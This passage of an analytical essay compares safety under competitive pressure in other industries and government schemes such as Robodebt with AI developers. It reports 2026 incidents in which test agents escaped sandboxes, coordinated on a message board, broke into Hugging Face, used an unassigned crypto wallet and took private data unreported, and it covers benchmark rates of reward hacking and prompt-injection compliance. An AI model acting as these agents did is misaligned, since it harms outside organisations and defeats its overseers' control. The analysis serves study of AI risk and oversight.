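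The improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered methodological errors, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman has published a reply. Both analyses support the conclusion that the sales did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous.

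Airlines and railways also stayed fairly safe after deregulation. Rose found no rise in accident risk after the US government deregulated airlines in 1978, even though less profitable airlines had more accidents. A wider review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covered American aviation and railways and British nuclear power. It found no widespread safety lapses from deregulation, and long-term safety improved in aviation and rail, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. But the researchers warned that rapid change can create problems during the transition, and that staff cuts and financial pressure can damage an organisation's attitude to safety.

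Outside pressure can protect workers too. A company under intense scrutiny for its profits can still become safer if someone is watching its safety record. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between profit targets and injuries where unions were strong, where injuries raised insurance costs more, and where companies depended on government contracts they could lose over a poor safety record. Stock analysts may also help, although their forecasts create the profit targets. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, and the effect is stronger where unions and internal controls are weak.

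### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

Strain is more dangerous when a company's accidents mainly harm others. An airline loses its own aircraft in a crash, but an AI failure may mainly harm people outside the company, as when the Gemini agents probed Epoch AI's website. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of that harm. Until courts have settled who pays, though, a developer short of cash has less reason to fear an accident than a factory whose insurance premiums rise after every injury.

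Safety is also hard to observe. A customer can judge within days whether a model is fast and useful, but not whether it has a one-in-a-million chance of acting outside its authority, and the developer may not know either. This makes cuts to testing easy to hide. It can also lead to the normalisation of deviance, because most unsafe releases will probably do no immediate harm.

AI developers face only some of the demand for leniency, because customers may reward weaker safeguards against misuse but not an agent that ignores instructions. Outside testers are more tempted to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them, since a strict tester can lose the next contract just as a strict garage loses customers.

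AI developers largely lack the forces that kept other industries safe. A dangerous incident does not automatically stop their income the way an emergency shutdown stops a reactor's, and few governments inspect them as closely as aviation authorities inspect airlines. If close inspection is what kept the largest airlines safe, large AI developers cannot count on the same protection. They may have more money than their smaller competitors, but money did not prevent Boeing's safety failures.

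## How have AI developers behaved under pressure?

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged in 2026 that their AI models had entered real computer systems without permission during research or security tests. These companies had little trouble raising money. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August estimate that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. If pressure contributed to the failures, it was probably the fear of falling behind rather than a shortage of money.

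### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access. Instead they got online, exchanged findings on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

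| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared system, and security staff open an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system, and agents get online again |
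| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its involvement |

OpenAI was very slow to detect the problem. The alert that exposed it came 54 days after the first unauthorised connection. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly told the public, two days after the alert.

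Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its own role. OpenAI credits its own monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company, asserts that by OpenAI's own account it found out only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. Willison (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials after an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The accounts may be compatible if an internal alert started the inquiry and the contact with Hugging Face completed it. In any case, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible.

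Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The team that saw the forbidden behaviour in late May did not get this information to the leaders who handled the July outage. Those leaders treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. They blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and let the tests resume.

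OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It used monitoring software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

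The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from that group made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. During an earlier training run, attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common, and the training had then reinforced them. But some agents read the message board and declined to take part. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it already used around its public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

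In the only independent investigation so far, two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that it notes every redaction by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions. About 1,200 agents had used the message board in the week the investigators examined (Greenblatt, 2026).

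OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. This left out the warnings in May and most of the response to the outage on 4 July. Outsiders therefore have a fairly good independent account of what the agents did, but rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what its managers did.

### Other failures

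After the break-in, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar activity. It had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI conceded that the restrictions on some models had not been ideal. It still considers the attack on Hugging Face the most severe case it has found.

Many of the incidents came to light months after they happened. OpenAI's public list of incidents had grown to 19 by the autumn, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune report relayed in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. On 26 June, an agent made a purchase with a cryptocurrency wallet that no tester had given it, and OpenAI discovered this in September. Another agent, asked to find public information, entered an organisation's internal system, changed it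 and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data without telling its evaluators. A third downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site blocked its first request. An Australian government website was also breached, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Some incidents did little damage. During the summer, OpenAI agents posted public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys at the Department of Education but gathered only public data. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the department's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. It disclosed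 the government incidents on 25 September.

The other developers blamed their test environments. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The first breach happened at least three months before the disclosure.

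The news site The Information first reported Meta's case, and Meta confirmed the report in August. A Meta spokesperson said Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models, had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access during a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide. The model then exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta has not named that company or explained what the model changed. Google also traced its incident to a test environment that someone had left connected to the internet.

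Tests inside a simulation help to separate the models' conduct from these configuration errors. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated network with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A misconfigured internet connection could not have caused these attacks, because the network was simulated.

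### Was haste the cause?

A configuration error explains only how an agent reached an outside system, so the developers that blamed misconfiguration still have to explain why their models attacked real companies when they could have stopped. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests that OpenAI's agents attacked because automatic graders had failed to notice cheating during training and so rewarded it. METR has called for independent investigators to check whether specific training runs produced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

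Haste could contribute to both problems, since a hurried company checks its sandboxes and graders less thoroughly. California argues that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development above safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has yet tested this claim.

Some of the evidence for haste comes from inside OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with its executives and board. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, which relays the Reuters report, researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. This is consistent with valuing speed, but the sources are anonymous, and a company can work like this out of habit rather than because of competition.

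The same weaknesses could cause a developer to lose custody of its AI systems. Many employees could read technical details of projects they did not work on. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a meeting room used by the company's leaders. Investigators also found that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects and its models' parameters in separate systems with restricted access.

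After July, OpenAI cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents search for weaknesses. The agents gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every service it had kept, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI could presumably have found many such flaws earlier with the same effort, but that would have used computing power it could otherwise have spent on making its models more capable. This trade-off is at the centre of Gan's race model.

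Weak procedures could also explain the missed warnings. OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs, and it is clarifying its rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test. It had tested the July sandbox, which failed because agents found previously unknown flaws. A company without competitors might have made the same mistakes, though it would probably have had less reason to restart its tests within days of an outage.

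Competitive pressure therefore probably contributed at OpenAI, but nothing published so far proves that it was decisive. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, Google and Meta, because a misconfigured test could result from haste, inexperience or a mistake. By the definitions used earlier, OpenAI came closest to recklessness, because its staff had seen agents escape their limits before the July tests, whereas the other companies have described errors they did not know about at the time.

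### Promises to pause

Evidence of competitive pressure is much clearer in the companies' written policies. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. In February 2026, it removed that pledge in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

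The change was part of a trend. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts rated nine developers, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Some made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that these voluntary commitments are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

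The new condition follows the reasoning in *Racing to the precipice*, where a developer can be only as careful as its lead allows. A company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead, and in Gan's model pausing alone achieves far less than a shared rule would. On this view, an unconditional promise to pause was never credible, and removing it is more honest than keeping it.

But these conditions can also prevent anyone from pausing. Suppose two developers are level and both discover that their newest models are too dangerous. Each has promised to pause only if it has a clear lead. Neither has one, so both continue, even though both would prefer to stop together. The promise therefore doesn't apply when the race is closest, which is when the race models predict the most danger. A condition can support restraint only if it also commits a developer to slow down when its rivals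 do. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium depends on this kind of behaviour.

The developer also judges for itself whether it has a lead. An executive who wants to continue can usually find a rival who seems close, particularly when companies keep their best models private. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, says that companies now plan to release systems even if this is demonstrably unsafe. His claim is harsher than the panel's shared finding, which concerns promises to pause. The panel also concluded more broadly that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were a poor guide to what their companies did.

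Safety frameworks have become fuller in some respects. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated theirs as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. However, some lack measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Some also leave the decision to company leaders, the people most exposed to competitive pressure. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

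Developers have also relaxed limits on misuse. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta moved from banning military uses of their models to seeking defence partnerships. This fits the earlier prediction that competition would weaken restrictions on customers before it weakened efforts to make systems obey, since governments are valuable customers. But the companies may also have changed their minds about whether military work is wrong.

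### Pauses in practice

Developers did pause some work in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It also moved staff to security and alignment work and held back its largest planned training run. It reports significant costs and delays to its research. One source told Reuters that about a quarter of the engineers responsible for OpenAI's live systems switched to improving security.

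OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, a research model in a supposedly isolated training environment used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July had proved insufficient.

OpenAI paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then began training its most capable models without internet access. This is a bigger concession than the pause because it has no fixed end and limits what the models can do during training.

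OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of a new model because of what its tests had found, according to reports relayed by IANS. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. By mid-November, the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited perhaps a few weeks longer for a new model, a real but fairly small commercial loss.

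Anthropic also showed restraint by stopping some of its work when it saw a specific problem, even though it had dropped its formal pledge to pause. It halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

All of these stops came after something went wrong, either in the outside world or in an internal test. The older pledges went further by requiring a developer to stop before an incident if its safeguards were inadequate. An executive can justify a short pause much more easily after an embarrassing break-in than when the danger is still hypothetical.

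Pressure to maintain legitimacy may have encouraged the pauses. By September, lawmakers and experts were urging AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace. In November, the week California sued, OpenAI named four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI linked the plan to a voluntary agreement with the White House.

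Outside pressure made OpenAI open only in some respects. California accuses it of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all known incidents. OpenAI says its effort has been extensive and transparent, and that it continues to work with the state. A company in this position may well publish a great deal voluntarily but resist disclosures that could help someone suing it.

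The pauses are weak evidence of how rivals respond to restraint. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon during OpenAI's 11-day pause, but companies spend months preparing such launches. Testing the models' predictions would require a developer to slow down long enough for competitors to change their plans.

### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank that publishes the AI Safety Index, hopes to offset competitive pressure by making safety practices visible and comparable. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered public evidence and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. Seven experts graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's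 *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the scores for xAI and DeepSeek.

| Developer | Score out of 4 | One change the reviewers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Restore its commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Stop leaders from overriding its safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Make clear who can halt a release |
| xAI | 0.65 | Build a substantial safety team |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Publish a safety framework |

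Meta came fourth, up from sixth in the previous edition, although the reviewers criticised it for suppressing dissent among its staff. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud took the next two places, and the French developer Mistral came last. The three failing companies are from the United States, China and Europe, so a developer's home country is a poor predictor of its grade. No company scored higher than C− for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe.

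The reasons for low grades vary. xAI's published framework has no procedure that connects a dangerous test result to a release decision. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a framework. The reviewers say that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. This may be a weakness, but a law could restrain a developer under pressure better than a promise the developer can rewrite.

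The index measures companies' stated practices more than their results. Reviewers can give more credit to a company that publishes detailed policies and answers the survey, so a careful company that does neither would score badly. Panel members choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ranking depends on one or two people.

A high score shows that a company has taken more precautions than its rivals, but those precautions may not cover its most dangerous work. The panel considered evidence up to 3 June, and OpenAI led the category for risk assessment. Within six weeks of that date, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a risk assessment. The panel had recommended that OpenAI examine the dangers of using models internally before using them widely.

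Direct tests of models give somewhat different results. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

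Another benchmark tests whether models follow malicious instructions hidden in material they have to read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, following them 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, while Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so 94.3% of the time. Google's results therefore range from nearly the worst to the best, depending on the model and the test, so a single grade for a whole company can hide large differences.

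These comparisons are not entirely fair. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to a lighter product line than Astra or Fable, and a developer that expects a test can train its model to do well on it. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, but it developed some of its benchmarks with Nvidia. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a good reason for other testers to repeat the comparison.

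The tracker covers released models with their normal training, but an unreleased model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's excellent result in December is compatible with its poor record in July. The incident gave the company a strong reason to train its next models not to cheat, and the December result may mean that such training worked.

### Why most known failures come from the leaders

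The admissions by Anthropic, Google and Meta partly support OpenAI's objection that the whole field faces these problems, though none of the three has described agents coordinating on the scale of OpenAI's. Far less is known about failures at xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which received the worst grades.

The first explanation is that leading developers have more capable models. A weaker model in the same faulty sandbox would probably have failed to get out, or done little once it was online. Leading developers also run more tests of hacking ability, because they have more reason to fear what their models can do. If this explanation is right, the leaders do have more serious failures, and other developers will have them too when they catch up. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the problem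 as universal, but weaker developers have repeatedly caught up with earlier generations of leading models.

The second reason is reporting bias. In an invented example, a leading developer runs 1,000 risky tests a year and loses control in 2% of them. It notices half of these 20 incidents and discloses 80% of those it notices, so the public hears of eight a year. A secretive follower runs 200 tests a year and loses control in 5% of them. It notices a tenth of these ten incidents and discloses a fifth of those it notices, so the public hears of one every five years. The follower is two and a half times as likely to lose control in any one test, but the leader looks worse because the public hears of 40 times as many of its incidents.

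OpenAI's record shows that such figures depend strongly on how developers look for incidents. Three of the four June incidents that Financiarul described came to light only in August or September, after the company began searching its old data. OpenAI's public list has 19 incidents, but California says the company admitted to more than 80 losses of control. The two counts may use different definitions, but if they are comparable, the public can see less than a quarter of the failures known to one of the world's most closely watched developers.

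Disclosure also depends on whether employees can report problems and outsiders can examine the systems. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published whistleblower protection policies when the index appeared. Outsiders can still find some failures. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so its claim needs independent confirmation, and a single attempt does not show whether the cause was an error, the model's own behavior or deliberate design.

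A lack of known incidents is weak evidence that a developer has its systems under control. The evidence is strongest when the company monitors its tests, lets outsiders check them and has a history of publishing bad news. If a company does none of these things, we should expect no known incidents whether it is careful or not.

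## Which organisations that deploy AI are most exposed?

An organisation that deploys an AI system can cause serious harm with it even if the developer built and tested it carefully. The developer shapes how the system behaves, but the deployer decides what it can access, who checks its work and what happens when it fails.

Excessive permissions can turn a small weakness in a good AI model into a large loss. For example, a city housing office might use an AI agent to answer tenants' letters. The agent only needs to read files and draft replies, but the office may also let it change rent records and issue refunds, because one broad permission is quicker to set up than several narrow ones. Someone could then hide an instruction in a letter telling the agent to pay out the office's money. Even the best model in Gray Swan's tests sometimes followed such instructions.

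A human reviewer can catch some errors, but only with enough time. A clerk who checks 200 drafts in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If the office triples its output without hiring anyone, the clerk has 48 seconds. Most drafts will be fine, so the clerk may also get used to approving them unread.

An office finds it harder to stop an AI agent once it has dismissed the staff who used to answer its letters. If a manager suspects a fault, stopping the agent will certainly and visibly halt the service, while the harm it would prevent may not exist. Many managers would wait for proof, so they may not use the off-switch even if it works.

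If an office depends on one supplier, and that supplier withdraws the model or changes its behaviour in an update, the office must accept the change or close the service. When thousands of deployers rely on the same model, they share its faults and may fail at the same time.

Giving AI systems broad permissions, doing little review, dismissing staff and relying on a single contract all save money or time at first. An organisation short of both is therefore likely to have several of these weaknesses at once.

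### Robodebt

The best evidence of how deployers fail under pressure comes from government agencies that used much simpler software. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, now called Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The system compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the income recipients declared each fortnight. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

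This averaging fails for people with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income while she receives benefits. Averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden income in all 13 fortnights on benefits. The law required the department to use her actual income in each fortnight.

RoboDebt's planned savings depended on removing staff from the process. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted recipients and employers, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to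 respond online.

The government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials had already been warned that the scheme might be unlawful, and more warnings followed.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not fit the law | The proposal to Cabinet omits averaging and claims that no new law is needed |
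| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people make contact | The department launches the full online system in September 2016 without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 – January 2017 | The media report wrong debts and a suicide | Ministers defend the scheme, and the department pauses the online system but later resumes it |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The department corrects single cases and otherwise ignores the rulings |
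| August 2018 | Outside solicitors' draft advice finds averaging impermissible | Officials never have the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government litigators find no legal basis for averaging | The department tries to end the court case by recalculating the debt as zero, and seeks more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot support a debt | The government stops relying on it in November |

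The savings target made it hard to change the scheme before launch. In 2014, one official objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that a director shared her doubts but felt he had too little time to act on them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) blames a rushed timetable, a manager's unreasonable pressure on her staff and the compliance branch's ignorance of social security law.

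Like the housing clerk, ministers had little time to catch the mistake. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone, and the Cabinet committee that approved them met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Its members relied mainly on summaries from the finance department.

After January 2017, stopping the scheme would also have been embarrassing. Ministers attacked critics in the media and insisted that the system had not changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry, but a senior official misled him about the legal advice. In his April 2017 report, he accepted that the system followed the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof against every other critic, so the failed inquiry made the scheme harder to stop.

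The two official inquiries disagree about motives. The royal commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the problem with averaging had gone away. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that some officials honestly saw the use of averaging as a continuation of an older practice. It concluded that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct and cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister. Both accounts describe officials who put delivering savings ahead of legal certainty, so the lesson about pressure holds whichever is right.

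The government planned to save A$4.7 billion through the Robodebt scheme, but the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to royal commission figures reported in InQld's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023). The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. After several class actions, the total cost had passed A$2.4 billion by June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

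### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, much of the pressure came from a political demand to fight fraud. From 2012, the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of childcare costs. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) adds that the authority regarded dual nationality as grounds for suspicion and stopped allowances without giving reasons.

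The failure lasted for years because nobody with the power to stop it did. Van Dam (2020), who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, explained in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and senior officials had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. The Dutch tax publisher Nextens describes an "overheated" political appetite for fighting fraud and reports that the inquiry also blamed parliament and the courts. A second inquiry concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to the injustice (Dutch House of Representatives, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*).

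A government that has promised to be tough on fraud will find it hard to admit that it has punished innocent parents. The whole Dutch cabinet had resigned over the scandal by the time parliament debated the findings on 19 January 2021, as Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) records.

Neither scandal involved powerful AI or a loss of control. Robodebt's software did what officials designed it to do, and they could have stopped it at any time. Continuing to run it after the warnings was at least reckless by the definitions used earlier.

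More capable AI could make such a scheme last longer. The department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries about Robodebt, which reduced the savings. An AI agent that could answer them cheaply would have removed one of the few costs of continuing. It might also have flagged problems with the averaging, but government lawyers had already done that in 2014, and the scheme went ahead anyway.

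### Armed forces and worn-down states

War could produce the same weaknesses faster. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. They suggest these conflicts could make loss of control more likely or more harmful in three ways.

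- **Deployment pressure.** An army in a hurry may put a system into command, logistics or intelligence work before anyone has made it reliable.
- **Wider permissions.** A long war uses up trained officials and money, so a government may let AI systems take over work that people used to do. The systems then have more information and more power to act without approval.
- **Harder detection.** Outsiders may not be able to see what is happening in a war zone or trace a failure to a particular system. Even if they can, nobody may have the access or authority to shut it down. Systems belonging to different sides may also interact in ways that none of their operators planned.

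In the formula for expected harm, deployment pressure mainly makes a lapse more likely, wider permissions make it more severe, and harder detection makes checks more likely to fail. The formula multiplies these factors, so a country with all three problems could be far more dangerous than any one of them alone would suggest.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and decline to quantify it. They also give good reasons why the effect might be small. Commanders may avoid an unpredictable weapon because its failure could lose a battle, and the safest systems may also turn out to be the most useful. AI could strengthen a weakened state by improving its records and reducing corruption, if it helps officials instead of replacing them. Satellite images and other public data may make conflict zones easier to observe. All three routes also require the countries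 or armed groups involved to obtain highly capable AI.

The public record does not show which organisations are most exposed. Ukraine and Russia have adopted new weapons quickly, but that does not show that either army skipped necessary tests or lost control of a system. The recent loss-of-control incidents that Kempkey and colleagues cite come from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, neither of which was at war. Armies also have strong reasons to hide their failures, so the lack of known cases is not reassuring.

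The argument about weakened institutions is the most convincing of the three because the peacetime cases partly support it. Australia had independent courts, a free press and several oversight bodies, but still took almost five years to act on the first legal warning. A government whose auditors have fled or joined the army would probably take longer.

### Companies told to adopt AI quickly

Some companies now pressure their staff to use AI. Shopify made effective use of it a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions both and studies another company, a mid-sized software business that set its engineers a numerical target.

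In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within 12 months. A pull request is a proposed software change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimate that AI use raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

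The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and the researchers found no clear increase linked to either the target or the use of AI. This is good evidence against a simple link between pressure and error, which should have made engineers undo a larger share of their changes.

It comes from a favourable case, though. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, encouraged experiments and gave its engineers a year. The indebted companies that Cohn and Wardlaw studied, where injuries rose, were in a much harder position.

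The reversal rate also misses many mistakes, because it counts only those that someone notices and undoes, and people at this company were looking less closely. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
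| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of errors can also grow while the rate falls. By April 2026, reversals per developer had risen 1.4-fold, and the rate fell only because total output had risen faster. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but He et al. cannot tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They also warn that their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

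People are reviewing code less elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for changes made with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Reviewers also became less thorough with all code. By June 2026, they wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had written on code in early 2024.

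Reviewers may pay the least attention to the least experienced contributors. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Developers with little responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

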